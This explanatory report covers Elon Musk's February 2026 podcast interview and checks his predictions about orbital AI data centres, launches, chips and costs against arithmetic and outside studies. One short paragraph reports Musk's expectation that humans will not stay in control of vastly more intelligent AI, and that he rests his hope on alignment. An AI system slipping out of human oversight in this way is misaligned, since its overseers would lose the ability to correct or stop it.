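# Elon Musk's February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison: the predictions and the evidence

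## The interview and the predictions in it

On 5 February 2026, two podcasts published an interview of almost three hours in which Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison questioned Elon Musk about artificial intelligence (AI), rockets, robots, China and US finances. Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, founded the AI company xAI, and in 2025 led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a federal cost-cutting effort. He predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI within three years, that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and that only AI and robots could save the United States from bankruptcy.

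Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast and, according to the technology publication Core Memory, has interviewed most of the major figures in AI. His book *The Scaling Era*, written with Gavin Leech, was published by Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe. Collison is Stripe's cofounder and president. He interviews founders over a drink on his own podcast, Cheeky Pint, which is why the interview took place in a mock bar with Guinness. According to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk met John Collison for a pint. Here's what happened* (2026), Patel generally asked the harder questions. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the conversation.

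Dwarkesh Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2026) runs for 2 hours 49 minutes. Dwarkesh Podcast and Cheeky Pint each published a transcript, and the two differ in small ways. In a passage about SpaceX's future, Musk says "if some of my predictions come true" in the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript and "if so many of my predictions come true" in Cheeky Pint's. Neither transcript includes a recording date, but Musk refers to his remarks at Davos, where the World Economic Forum met in late January, so the interview was recorded at most a couple of weeks before it was published.

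### The merger and the share sale

SpaceX bought xAI that same week. SpaceX's later stock market filing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates the merger to 2 February and describes it as a deal between companies under common control. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the combined company's value at $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses.

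Before the interview, Musk had already made its central forecast part of his case for the merger. According to Telecompetitor's summary, his merger memo described satellites that would yield 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton, launches that would add 100 gigawatts a year, and an eventual path to a terawatt a year. SpaceDaily reported that the constellation, which SpaceX calls Starmind, was intended to have one million satellites.

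SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) expected the sale later in the year, and *xAI Blasts Off* cited a report that SpaceX hoped to raise about $50 billion, possibly as early as June. (In June SpaceX registered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or about $75 billion.) Companies preparing such a sale have to be careful about what their executives say in public. Musk told his hosts that saying too much could delay it, and he declined to discuss merging xAI with Tesla for the same reason. When Collison asked whether SpaceX was going public because orbital computing would cost more than private investors could supply, Musk answered only that public markets hold at least ten times as much capital, perhaps a hundred times. Perhaps out of caution, he gave no price for a launch, a satellite or a chip factory, which are the first figures anyone would need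 to check the claim about cost.

### Terms

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and a terawatt (TW) is 1,000 GW. The United States uses about 500 GW of electricity on average. AI runs in data centres, buildings full of computers whose main component is the GPU, a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. People in the industry often measure AI capacity by the power the chips draw, and Patel put the world's total at 20 to 25 GW.

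Musk's rule of thumb for data centers on the ground was that one gigawatt of generating capacity supports about 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 3 kilowatts each. The chip itself draws much less, but the operator also has to power the networking, storage and ordinary processors, then add 40% for cooling on the hottest day of a Memphis summer, and then another 20 to 25% so some generators can go offline for servicing.

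Training produces an AI model by running it over large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of a model, for instance to answer a question. Musk expects most of the computing in orbit to be inference. He added that inference already makes up most of training. Training can include inference because in a method called reinforcement learning, the model uses inference to attempt a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores.

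An orbital data centre is a satellite or group of linked satellites that carries AI chips, powers them with sunlight and cools them by radiating heat into space. Its specific power is the electrical power it delivers per unit of mass. Musk assumes 100 kilowatts per ton.

### From electricity to the national debt

In the interview, Musk connected the subjects his companies work on. He said chip output is growing almost exponentially while electricity output outside China is nearly flat, so companies will eventually own chips they can't power.

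Patel objected that energy makes up only 10 to 15% of a data centre's lifetime cost. Most of the rest is chips, which are hard to repair in orbit. Musk replied that new chips fail early if they fail at all, so a company can weed out the bad ones on the ground, and that he was concerned about the availability of electricity, not its price. Utilities take a year just to study a large new connection. Gas turbine makers have sold their output through 2030, because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. Tariffs on imported solar panels run to several hundred percent. xAI had to connect a set of turbines to get a gigawatt for its own chips and, after permit trouble in Tennessee, put the power plant across the state line in Mississippi.

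The interviewers asked Musk why he wouldn't cover part of Nevada with solar panels instead of putting them in orbit. By Patel's figures, a terawatt of steady power would take about four terawatts of panels, since panels on the ground average a quarter of their peak output, and they would cover 1% of the country's land. Musk answered that the obstacles are permits and how fast factories can make solar cells. He said a panel in orbit yields about five times as much energy as one on the ground and needs no batteries for the night, which makes the power ten times cheaper.

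Musk conflated the claim that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI with the claim that it is the only place where AI can keep growing. The second could be true even if the first is false. If power on the ground ran short, for example, companies might compute in orbit even though it cost more.

Going to orbit creates new shortages. A million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per ton, comes to 100 GW. Patel estimated that launching them would take about 10,000 flights a year of Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, or more than one an hour, and Musk agreed. SpaceX designed Starship to be fully reusable but has not yet achieved that. Musk said the biggest remaining problem is making a heat shield that survives repeated flights. Each year's satellites would also need 100 GW of solar cells and, at a kilowatt per chip, 100 million chips. Existing factories cannot make that many chips, so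 Musk proposes to build his own factory, the TeraFab, for logic chips, memory and packaging. He worried most about memory. He said the scarce input is electricity over a one-year horizon and chips over three to four years.

He also said that scaling AI in space takes humanoid robots. China has four times the population of the United States and, by his estimate, refines twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined. He concluded that America "can't win with just humans", but might with Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, which could do the refinery and factory work that Americans do not. Patel objected that this was circular, because building a million robots takes the manufacturing strength that the robots are meant to provide, and China already has it. Musk thought a small number of robots could start building more and close the loop of robots building robots "pretty quickly". He argued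 that chips inside robots and cars would also avoid the electricity shortage, because owners can charge the machines at night, when American power plants have some 500 GW to spare.

Musk also thinks the growth that AI and these robots would bring is the only remedy for the national debt. Interest on the debt now exceeds a trillion dollars a year, more than the military budget. Patel asked what the point of DOGE's cuts had been if the economy was about to grow at double-digit rates. Musk said they were meant to delay bankruptcy until the AI and robots arrived.

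Musk does not expect humans to stay in charge of AI vastly more intelligent than they are. He places his hope in giving it the right values, a version of what researchers call alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend). In the nearer future, he worries that governments could use AI and robots to suppress their own populations.

### Predictions with a date

The table lists the predictions precise enough to check, in order of deadline. The wording is the same in both transcripts, and the deadlines run from the date of publication. "Digital human emulation" is Musk's term for AI that can do anything a person can do at a computer.

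| Prediction | Musk's words | Deadline | Hedges and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI chips than power to run them | "The chip output will exceed the ability to turn chips on" | End of 2026 | Concerns large clusters, not chips in cars and robots |
| Digital human emulation | "I'd be surprised by the end of this year" if it "has not been solved" | End of 2026 | Musk named no test |
| China's electricity output passes three times that of the US | "this year China will exceed three times US electricity output" | End of 2026 | "I think" |
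| Tesla's AI5 chip goes into production | "around the second quarter-ish of next year, hopefully" | Mid-2027 | "probably" |
| Space is the cheapest place for AI | "the most economically compelling place to put AI will be space" | August 2028 to February 2029 | Depends on cheap access to space |
| A million tons a year to orbit | "let's say three or four years from now" | February 2029 to February 2030 | An assumption in a calculation, introduced with "if" |
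| 100 GW of chips a year | "chips that can take 100 gigawatts by 2030" | 2030 | Something "we want"; "Success is not guaranteed" |
| More AI launched each year than exists on Earth | "every year more AI in space than the cumulative total on Earth" | February 2031 | "I think probably" |
| AI exceeds all human intelligence together | "AI will exceed the sum of all human intelligence" | February 2031 to February 2032 | "I think maybe" |

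Some of these predictions are easier to check than others. Statisticians publish China's electricity output every year, but nobody publishes a figure for the sum of human intelligence, and Musk proposed no way to measure it. He came closest to giving a measure for his claim about cost, when he called space the cheapest way to "generate tokens", the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Comparing the cost per token in orbit and on the ground is therefore a fair test of that claim.

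The February 2031 prediction becomes harder to meet as companies build more data centres on the ground, because SpaceX would have to launch more in a single year to exceed them. Musk expected "a few hundred gigawatts per year" of new AI in orbit by then, while Patel estimated the whole world's total in early 2026 at 20 to 25 GW. The 100 GW goal for chips is four to five times Patel's total, and the launch forecast would require that yearly output to multiply again soon after 2030.

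Musk made other forecasts without giving dates. He said that after an agonizingly slow start, production of the third version of Optimus would reach a million units a year. He agreed with Patel that AI and robots would bring double-digit economic growth within what Patel called "a matter of years". He said that companies consisting only of AI and robots would "very quickly" outperform any company with people in it. He also said that launches from Earth could carry at most about a terawatt of AI a year, and that to go beyond that he would build satellites on the Moon and send them into space with an electromagnetic launcher.

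### What Musk did not say

Several quotations in circulation differ from the transcripts. Musk called Optimus the "infinite money glitch", a gamer's term for a bug that gives players endless money, not the "infinite money machine". When Collison pointed out that land and copper would still run short, Musk dropped "infinite" and predicted instead an economy many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

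Nobody in the interview gave the $38.5 trillion figure for the national debt. Musk mentioned the trillion dollars in interest but not the total debt. Nobody used the phrase "universal high income" or the word "deflation" either. Musk has spoken of a universal high income on other occasions, but here he said almost nothing about how people would earn a living once robots do the work.

The title of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, which predicts that space will be the cheapest place for AI "in 36 months", reads like a quotation but condenses two remarks. In both, Musk gave 36 months as the outer limit and thought 30 more likely. People also often quote his line on government without its opening words, "I think maybe the biggest danger". His forecast that China "will utterly dominate" was conditional on the United States having no breakthrough innovations.

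Press reports added errors. Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, attributed Patel's estimate of 10,000 launches to Musk and reported that Musk complained about a shortage of wind turbines, when he had spoken only of gas turbines. The headline also understated Musk's prediction, which was that in five years the AI capacity launched into orbit each year would exceed the total on Earth.

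## The arithmetic of running AI in orbit

Simple arithmetic is enough to check most of the physical claims Musk made in the interview, and most of them hold up. He was about right on sunlight, radiators, launches and, if memory chips are included, chip wafers. He was wrong by a factor of a thousand about the Sun, but his plans for this decade don't rely on that number. Those plans do depend heavily on his assumption that each ton of satellite will deliver 100 kilowatts. SpaceX's first design falls short of that, and figures in two outside studies imply about a quarter as much.

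SpaceX presented that first design, called AI1, in June 2026. The web page for SpaceX's *Starmind* lists a wingspan of 70 metres, a computing load of 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, and a specific power of 70 kilowatts per ton, so the satellite should weigh around two tons. *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* (Kenney, 2026) adds that its solar array produces 250 watts per square metre and its radiator area is 110 square metres. Musk estimates that it carries as much computing hardware as one Nvidia GB300 rack, which holds 72 GPUs.

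### Sunlight

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1.36 kilowatts to every square metre that faces the Sun. Manufacturers rate ground panels at 1 kilowatt of sunlight per square metre, roughly a clear noon. Over a year of nights, clouds and low sun, a panel with the 25% capacity factor that Patel used averages a quarter of its rating. The ratio is therefore

1.36 ÷ (1 × 0.25) = 5.4,

and Musk's "about five times" is fair. At a sunnier site with a 30% capacity factor it falls to 4.5. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of whether the idea is technically and economically feasible, puts the advantage over a good ground site at three to five times.

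The calculation assumes that the satellite is almost always in sunlight. A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit can achieve this. It passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, with only short eclipses in one season. When Patel said the launches would have to go to polar orbit, Musk disagreed, saying that a satellite that goes high enough gets out of Earth's shadow. That is true at 36,000 kilometres, where the shadow never covers more than about 5% of an orbit, but at 2,000 kilometres, the top of the range SpaceX applied for, it can cover more than a quarter.

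SpaceX plans to put only some of its satellites in constant sun. The sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, has 998,240 of them. Half would fly at about 30 degrees to the equator and between roughly 690 and 980 kilometres up. A satellite in those orbits would be in the dark for between a fifth and just over a third of each lap. Its panels would yield 3.5 to 4.4 times as much as ground panels, compared with 5.4 times in constant sun, and it would have to carry batteries or stop computing for up to 35 minutes at a time. Musk's claim that panels in space need no batteries holds only for the other half, which includes AI1 because SpaceX intends it for sun-synchronous orbit.

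### Heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and in a vacuum a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power $P$ that a surface radiates:

$$P = \varepsilon \sigma A T^4$$

Here $A$ is the area, $T$ is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), $\sigma$ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and $\varepsilon$, the emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the surface radiates.

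Musk said that raising a radiator's operating temperature by 20% in kelvin halves its mass. This is right if mass is proportional to area, because each square metre then sheds 1.2⁴ = 2.07 times as much heat, so the radiator needs only 48% of the area. A 20% increase takes a radiator from 20 °C to 79 °C. According to Forethought, today's chips slow themselves down at around 83 to 85 °C, and their liquid coolant has to run 15 to 25 degrees below that, which in practice limits it to about 40 to 60 °C. Going from 20 to 60 °C reduces the area by 40%. Halving it requires chips that tolerate more heat, and Musk said that running hotter is the main thing he would change in a chip for space.

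AI1's published figures are enough to work out how hot its radiator has to be. At peak load it sheds 150,000 watts from 110 square metres, or 1,364 watts per square metre of panel. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each face has to shed 682 watts per square metre. With an emissivity of 0.92, which *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) uses as a nearly ideal value,

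$$T = \left(\frac{682}{0.92 \times 5.67 \times 10^{-8}}\right)^{1/4} \approx 338 \text{ K, or } 65\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

The Earth also heats the radiator. *Preliminary Thermal Analysis of Small Satellites*, a paper that NASA hosts, gives the planet's infrared as 218 to 228 watts per square metre. If one face of the radiator pointed straight down and absorbed about 200 watts per square metre, the radiator would settle at 77 °C under peak load and 60 °C under the average load of 120 kilowatts.

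The design is possible but leaves little margin. At average load, the radiator's temperature is at the top of Forethought's range for coolant, and at peak load it is well above that range. The coolant also has to be somewhat warmer than the radiator. SpaceX could turn the panel to face the Earth less directly, but it will probably still want chips that can run hot.

In *The Math Behind SpaceX's AI1*, Rodak used the same numbers and got a radiator temperature of 134 °C. Rodak concluded that the satellite cannot work without large heat pumps, because a radiator hotter than the chips cannot cool them. Rodak calls the radiator dual-sided, but 134 °C is the answer for a panel that radiates from one side. If SpaceX's 110 square metres already counts both faces, Rodak's answer is right and AI1 has a serious problem. According to SpaceWar, one ideal face at 70 °C radiates about 780 watts per square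 metre. At that rate, a two-sided panel of AI1's size would shed 172 kilowatts.

People often compare these radiators with the International Space Station's. The station sheds roughly 70 kilowatts through 422 square metres of radiator, according to a SemiAnalysis figure cited by Tom's Hardware. That is 166 watts per square metre, an eighth of what AI1 needs. Much of the difference arises because the station's radiators run colder, with ammonia leaving them at about −40 °C.

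Mechanical designers worry more about the radiator's weight than its temperature. The station's radiators are a poor precedent because they shed only about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, AI1's radiator would weigh 11.5 tons, more than five times the planned weight of the whole satellite. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the radiator's weight to between 0.4 and 0.9 tons, but nobody has flown such panels at this scale. NASA's ground tests suggest about 90 watts per kilogram, and a radiator with that performance would take up most of AI1's planned two tons.

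*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* proposes eliminating the separate radiator by spreading the chips across the solar array, whose structure would radiate their heat. The chips turn the panel's electricity back into heat, so the panel has to shed only as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun. If its surface absorbs as well as it radiates, a panel facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square metre, radiates heat from both faces, and settles at about 58 °C, not counting heat from the Earth. That is cool enough for present chips if the heat spreads evenly.

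### Launches

Patel's estimate of 10,000 flights a year for 100 gigawatts, or one flight every 53 minutes, is right if each ton supplies 100 kilowatts and each flight carries 100 tons.

The assumed power per ton affects the result more than the arithmetic does. AI1's figure is 70 kilowatts per ton. In one of its scenarios, Forethought equates 1,095 launches with about 4 gigawatts. At the 150 tons it expects a reusable Starship to carry, that is only about 24 kilowatts per ton. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), an engineering assessment, treats an extra $1,000 per kilowatt as equivalent to about $25 per kilogram in one of its cases, which implies 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or 25 kilowatts per ton.

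| Specific power | Mass for 100 GW | Flights at 100 tons | Flights at 150 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW per ton (Musk) | 1.0 million tons | 10,000 | 6,700 |
| 70 kW per ton (AI1) | 1.4 million tons | 14,300 | 9,500 |
| 24 kW per ton (implied by Forethought) | 4.2 million tons | 42,000 | 28,000 |

With AI1's figure and a 150-ton payload, the total is back near 10,000. With the heavier satellites, it is about three times that. At Musk's 100 kilowatts per ton, all the equipment for each kilowatt has to weigh 10 kilograms. A radiator at 175 watts per kilogram, near the low end of Forethought's range, would take up 5.7 kilograms, leaving 4.3 kilograms for four square metres of solar panel, the chips, the structure and the lasers.

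Musk told Patel that as few as 20 or 30 ships could make 10,000 flights a year. A ship that flies every 30 hours makes 292 flights a year, so 10,000 flights would take about 34 ships, which is close to Musk's estimate. With only 20 ships, each would have to fly every 17.5 hours. SpaceX's shortest turnaround so far is nine days, with the smaller Falcon rocket. At that rate, 10,000 flights a year would take about 250 ships.

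The number of ships SpaceX would have to build depends on how long each one lasts as well as how many are in service. The most-used Falcon has made 33 repeat flights. If Starships wore out after about as many, SpaceX would go through around 300 a year. That is within its ambitions, since Forethought reports that SpaceX has discussed eventually building about 365 a year. For a fleet of 30 to be enough, each ship would have to survive hundreds of trips through the atmosphere.

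If Musk's "few hundred gigawatts per year" means 300, the plan needs 3 million tons of payload a year at his figure of 100 kilowatts per ton. At 100 tons per flight, that is 30,000 flights a year, or one every 17 or 18 minutes, which would take about 100 ships each flying every 30 hours. Musk said SpaceX was preparing for 10,000 flights a year and maybe 20,000 or 30,000, so his figures are consistent with each other. But *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) counts only about 145 Starship launches a year that US authorities have approved or cleared across three sites. With the same payload and power per ton, those launches could carry 1.45 gigawatts a year.

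SpaceX would also use up its satellite licence quickly. The FCC licensed up to a million satellites in November 2026. A million AI1s would supply 120 gigawatts in total, the figure that Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) gives for the constellation. But SpaceX's goal is 100 gigawatts every year, which would take 833,000 satellites of that size annually. At that rate, SpaceX would reach the licence's limit within 15 months. At 300 gigawatts a year, it would do so in under five months. SpaceX must therefore either build much bigger satellites or ask the FCC to license several million more.

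Musk based his limit of about a terawatt a year for launches from Earth on the supply of fuel, and the limit is reasonable. Launching a terawatt would take 100,000 flights, each burning about 4,500 tons of propellant by Forethought's figure. Somewhat over a fifth of that is methane, so the flights would use around 100 million tons of it, or more than a tenth of US natural gas production.

### Chips and memory

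Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. The largest chip their machines can expose at once, called a full reticle, measures 26 by 33 millimetres. Musk's figure of a kilowatt per full-reticle chip fits current hardware. A GB300 rack uses about 140 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, each made of two full-size chips, or just under a kilowatt per chip.

About 60 whole chips of this size fit on a wafer. If every one worked, the 100 million chips for 100 gigawatts would take 1.7 million wafers a year, or about 140,000 a month. If only 60% worked, they would take about 230,000 a month.

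Patel concluded that the plan meant millions of wafers a month, and Musk agreed that it "could be north of a million". That is far more than the plan would need for logic chips alone, since a million wafers a month would yield 720 million chips a year, enough for 720 gigawatts. Patel had begun by asking about a terawatt, which would need about 1.4 million wafers a month, and the two targets may have got mixed up.

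But Musk went on to say "You've got to do the memory too". A GB300 GPU has two full-size logic chips and eight stacks of twelve memory chips, so each logic chip needs 48 memory chips. Each memory chip is about 11 millimetres square, and about 520 fit on a wafer. 100 million logic chips would therefore need 4.8 billion memory chips a year, which take around 9 million wafers, or 770,000 a month. Logic and memory together come to about 900,000 wafers a month before any losses, so "north of a million" is a good estimate for 100 gigawatts. Memory accounts for more than five-sixths of those wafers, which supports Musk's remark that memory worried him more than logic.

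### The Sun and the Moon

Musk argued that computing must eventually leave the Earth because the planet receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. That figure is correct. He then said that a millionth of the Sun's output would be roughly 100,000 times the electricity civilisation generates, "give or take an order of magnitude."

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a millionth of that is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. The world generates about 3.5 × 10¹² watts (3.5 terawatts) of electricity on average. A millionth of the Sun's output is therefore about 100 million times the world's electricity generation, so Musk was off by three orders of magnitude.

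The Sun produces more power than Musk claimed, so his example of collecting a millionth of it would take longer to achieve. At a terawatt of new satellites a year, it would take 380 million years. SpaceX's licence application, quoted in a public notice from the FCC (2026), nevertheless describes the constellation as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star.

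Musk wants to build a mass driver, a long electromagnetic launch track, on the Moon. Factories there would make solar cells from the silicon in lunar soil and radiators from its aluminium. The chips are light, so they would at first come from Earth. His numbers are again consistent. The launch speed he gave, 2.5 kilometres per second, is just above the Moon's escape velocity of 2.4. At 100 kilowatts per ton, adding a petawatt (1,000 terawatts) a year would require launching 10 billion tons a year, the top of the range he mentioned.

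Accelerating a kilogram to that speed takes about 3.1 megajoules, which a satellite producing 100 watts per kilogram would make up in about nine hours, so energy would not rule out the plan. The scale is a bigger problem. Ten billion tons a year is more than all the coal the world mines, and the track would have to launch over 300 tons every second. A petawatt of computing would also need a trillion full-size chips a year, 10,000 times Musk's goal for 2030. None of his dated predictions depends on the Moon.

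### Radiation, repairs and links

Patel asked how chips would cope with radiation, and Musk treated it as a small problem. Test results mostly support him. Radiation wears chips out over time and also flips individual bits in memory between 0 and 1. On wear, Forethought reports that Google exposed its Trillium AI chip to 15 kilorads, about 20 times the dose a shielded chip would receive in five years at 550 kilometres, and saw no permanent faults. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) cites NASA studies in which ordinary commercial GPUs survived up to 6 kilorads, although radiation occasionally interrupted them and they had to restart. SpaceX's sample layout is higher, from about 690 to 1,000 kilometres, where the dose is larger. Google's 20-fold margin should cover some of the increase, but its tests were matched to 550 kilometres, so it is still unclear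 how the chips would do at 1,000.

Musk argued that a few bit flips don't matter in a model with trillions of parameters. This is plausible for inference, where the parameters stay fixed and the satellite can reload them from a clean copy. It is less convincing for the software that runs the machine, and Musk himself said conventional programs are much more sensitive. Standard error-correcting memory, which stores about 12.5% extra data, repairs almost all single flips. Forethought estimates that 0.01 to 0.1 errors per GPU per year would go uncorrected. For a satellite with 72 GPUs, that is between one and seven a year, which an operator could handle by restarting.

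Repair is the more serious problem, and weeding out bad chips on the ground, as Musk proposed, would solve only part of it. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days in a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Not every failure destroys a chip, and Forethought takes the annual loss to be about 9%. Technicians can replace failed cards on the ground, but in orbit the losses would compound, leaving about 62% of the chips (0.91⁵) working after five years. On average, about 80% of the fleet would be running over that period.

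If testing on the ground halved the failure rate, as Musk's argument might suggest, about 79% of the chips would still work after five years. The lack of dust and humidity in space helps, but radiation and repeated heating and cooling could raise the failure rate. Forethought considers the failure rate in orbit one of the largest unknowns, and only chips that have spent years there will resolve it. Even chips that still work go out of date, and Scientific American reports that operators would have to replace them every five to six years. A programme that launches 100 gigawatts a year would therefore level off at 500 to 600 gigawatts in orbit.

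Finally, the satellites have to exchange data with each other and with the ground, which SpaceX plans to do almost entirely with lasers through its Starlink network. The links look adequate for inference. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a model of several trillion parameters, so one satellite could process a query on its own and send back a small amount of text. The trip from low orbit adds only a few milliseconds.

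Training a large model is much harder, because thousands of GPUs have to exchange results at every step. On the ground, a GB300 rack connects to the rest of its cluster at close to 58 terabits per second. Today's commercial laser links between satellites carry at most about 0.1 terabits per second over thousands of kilometres. Google hopes to get 1 to 2 terabits per second from each pair of transceivers in its rival project, Suncatcher, by flying the satellites within about a kilometre of each other. The startup Starcloud would avoid the problem by docking 40-megawatt modules to a single structure, which nobody has tried. Musk's expectation that orbital computing will be mostly inference is consistent with these limits. Reinforcement learning might be a partial exception, since a satellite could run practice attempts on its own and send the results down for the training step.

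None of these calculations shows that the plan is physically impossible. *Orbital Data Centers* likewise calls such satellites technically feasible but "not automatically competitive" with data centres on the ground. Whether they compete depends largely on mass. Musk assumes 10 kilograms per kilowatt, while the two outside studies assume about 40, which would make each kilowatt about four times as expensive to launch at any given launch price. Physics does not determine that price or when SpaceX could fly a Starship every hour.

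## What cost models say about computing in orbit and on the ground

Patel told Musk that energy is only 10 to 15% of a data centre's lifetime cost. If so, even free electricity would make computing at most 10 to 15% cheaper. Computing in orbit would save money only if the extra costs of launch, satellites and chips that nobody can repair were less than that saving.

Patel was right about energy, but computing in orbit could also reduce other costs. *To Boldly Go*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), puts the cost of running one of Nvidia's B300 GPUs on the ground at $2.37 an hour. About $1.81 of that pays for the computers, $0.36 for the building with its cooling and electrical equipment, and $0.21 for operations, mostly electricity. A satellite doesn't need the building, so it could save at most the last two costs, which total $0.57 an hour,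 or 24%.

Musk was more concerned about getting power quickly than about its price, and faster access to power could justify computing in orbit even if it costs more. Nishball and colleagues estimate that opening 200 megawatts of data centre capacity six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $2 to $2.50 per watt. The consulting firm BCG doubts that orbital data centres will match those on the ground on cost, but still expects them to win 10 to 15% of the AI data centre market by 2040, partly because governments would pay extra to keep sensitive data out of other countries.

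A shortage of power on the ground would also raise prices there, which would help orbit compete on cost. According to Nishball and colleagues, a data centre on the grid costs $12 to $15 per watt to build, and one with its own generators costs $15 to $20. The cost passes $20 once builders also have to pay for new factories to make turbines and transformers. Philip Johnston, who runs the orbital computing startup Starcloud, similarly argued in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that each new data centre on Earth costs more than the last because builders use up the easy sites first.

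Computing on the ground still costs far less than computing in orbit, though. A data centre on the ground would have to cost about $290 per watt to build before orbit became cheaper, according to Nishball and colleagues' 2026 figures. They also expect chips to run short before power over the next few years, and a chip shortage would limit computing in orbit as much as on the ground.

### Is solar power ten times cheaper in space?

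Musk's tenfold figure started from a price of $0.25 to $0.30 per watt for Chinese solar cells and excluded launch costs. With a 25% capacity factor, one watt of continuous power on the ground takes four watts of panels, or $1.00 to $1.20 of cells, compared with about $0.20 of cells in orbit. The saving is around a dollar per watt, so at a launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, a solar array would have to produce about 1,500 watts per kilogram for the saving to cover its launch.

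Orbit compares better when the cost of solar power on the ground includes batteries. Forethought estimates that solar power in space would cost the same as off-grid solar on the ground, including storage and backup, once launches cost about $250 per kilogram. At $50 per kilogram, power in space would cost $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour. Nishball and colleagues assume $87 per megawatt-hour for power on the ground and give $110 to $170 for a data centre that generates its own. Power in space would then be two to seven times cheaper, a large advantage but less than tenfold.

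On Patel's figures, even a tenfold cut in the price of energy would reduce the cost of computing by only 9 to 13.5%.

### Launch cost per watt

The cost of launching a watt of computing is

$$\text{launch cost per watt} = \frac{\text{price per kilogram}}{\text{watts per kilogram}}.$$

Musk's 100 kilowatts per ton equals 100 watts per kilogram. The table also shows the result for SpaceX's published AI1 figure and for the heavier satellites in *Orbital Data Centers*.

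| Launch price | 100 W/kg (Musk) | 70 W/kg (AI1) | 25 W/kg (*Orbital Data Centers*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 per kg | $15.00 | $21.40 | $60.00 |
| $200 per kg | $2.00 | $2.90 | $8.00 |
| $100 per kg | $1.00 | $1.40 | $4.00 |

Forethought and BCG both use about $1,500 per kilogram for launches today. Some other studies start from the list price of SpaceX's Falcon 9, around $3,400 to $3,600 per kilogram.

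A building on the ground lasts about 15 years and a satellite about five, so comparing them means counting five years of ground costs. On Nishball and colleagues' figures, five years of building and operating costs on the ground come to about $13 per watt, including interest. At today's launch price, launching even Musk's light satellite costs more than that. At $200 per kilogram, launching it would cost only $2 per watt, and the satellite itself would be the larger expense. Nishball and colleagues' 2026 satellite costs about $49 per watt, excluding launch and computers.

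SpaceX has one advantage over everyone else here, since it pays what a launch costs and not what it charges customers. Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build and estimates the cost per kilogram from how often each part flies:

| How often Starship flies | Cost per kg |
|---|---|
| Once, then thrown away | $475 |
| Booster 10 times, ship once | $228 |
| Both stages 10 times | $93 |
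| Both stages 25 times | $51 |
| Both stages 100 times | $19 |

So the ship has to survive re-entry and fly again. About ten flights would be enough to get below $100. Starship had reached orbit only twice as of December 2026, according to Canales.

### What the published models include

Canales counted four independent models in which computing in orbit costs about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on the ground. He discloses that he once worked for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's licence. Across a wider set of estimates, the ratio ranges from one-twentieth to more than four, largely because the estimates include different costs.

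Starcloud published the lowest figure. In *Why we should train AI in space*, Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024) estimated that a 40-megawatt cluster would cost $8.2 million over ten years in space and $167 million on land. They left out the computers, which they expected to cost the same in both places, and assumed that a satellite's body costs about as much as a building. They also assumed that one $5 million launch could carry the whole data centre. At their price of $30 per kilogram, that launch would carry 167 tons, so the design would have to deliver 240 watts per kilogram, more than three times AI1's figure. In March 2026 Johnston cited a launch price of $500 per kilogram, according to Canales. At that price, launching 167 tons would cost $83 million.

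Google's paper on its Suncatcher project, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), is more careful but narrower. It compares the cost of launching a satellite, per kilowatt of power the satellite produces, with the cost of buying a kilowatt of electricity on the ground. The calculation uses a 575-kilogram Starlink satellite with panels estimated to produce 28 kilowatts, and spreads the launch cost over five years. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, this comes to about $810 per kilowatt per year, within the $570 to $3,000 that American data centres pay for power. At $3,600 per kilogram, it is $14,700.

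They said this was not a full economic analysis. It omits the cost of building the satellite, and a Starlink doesn't carry AI servers or the radiators to cool them. The result shows that launch costs could stop being prohibitive, but not that computing in orbit would be cheaper than on the ground.

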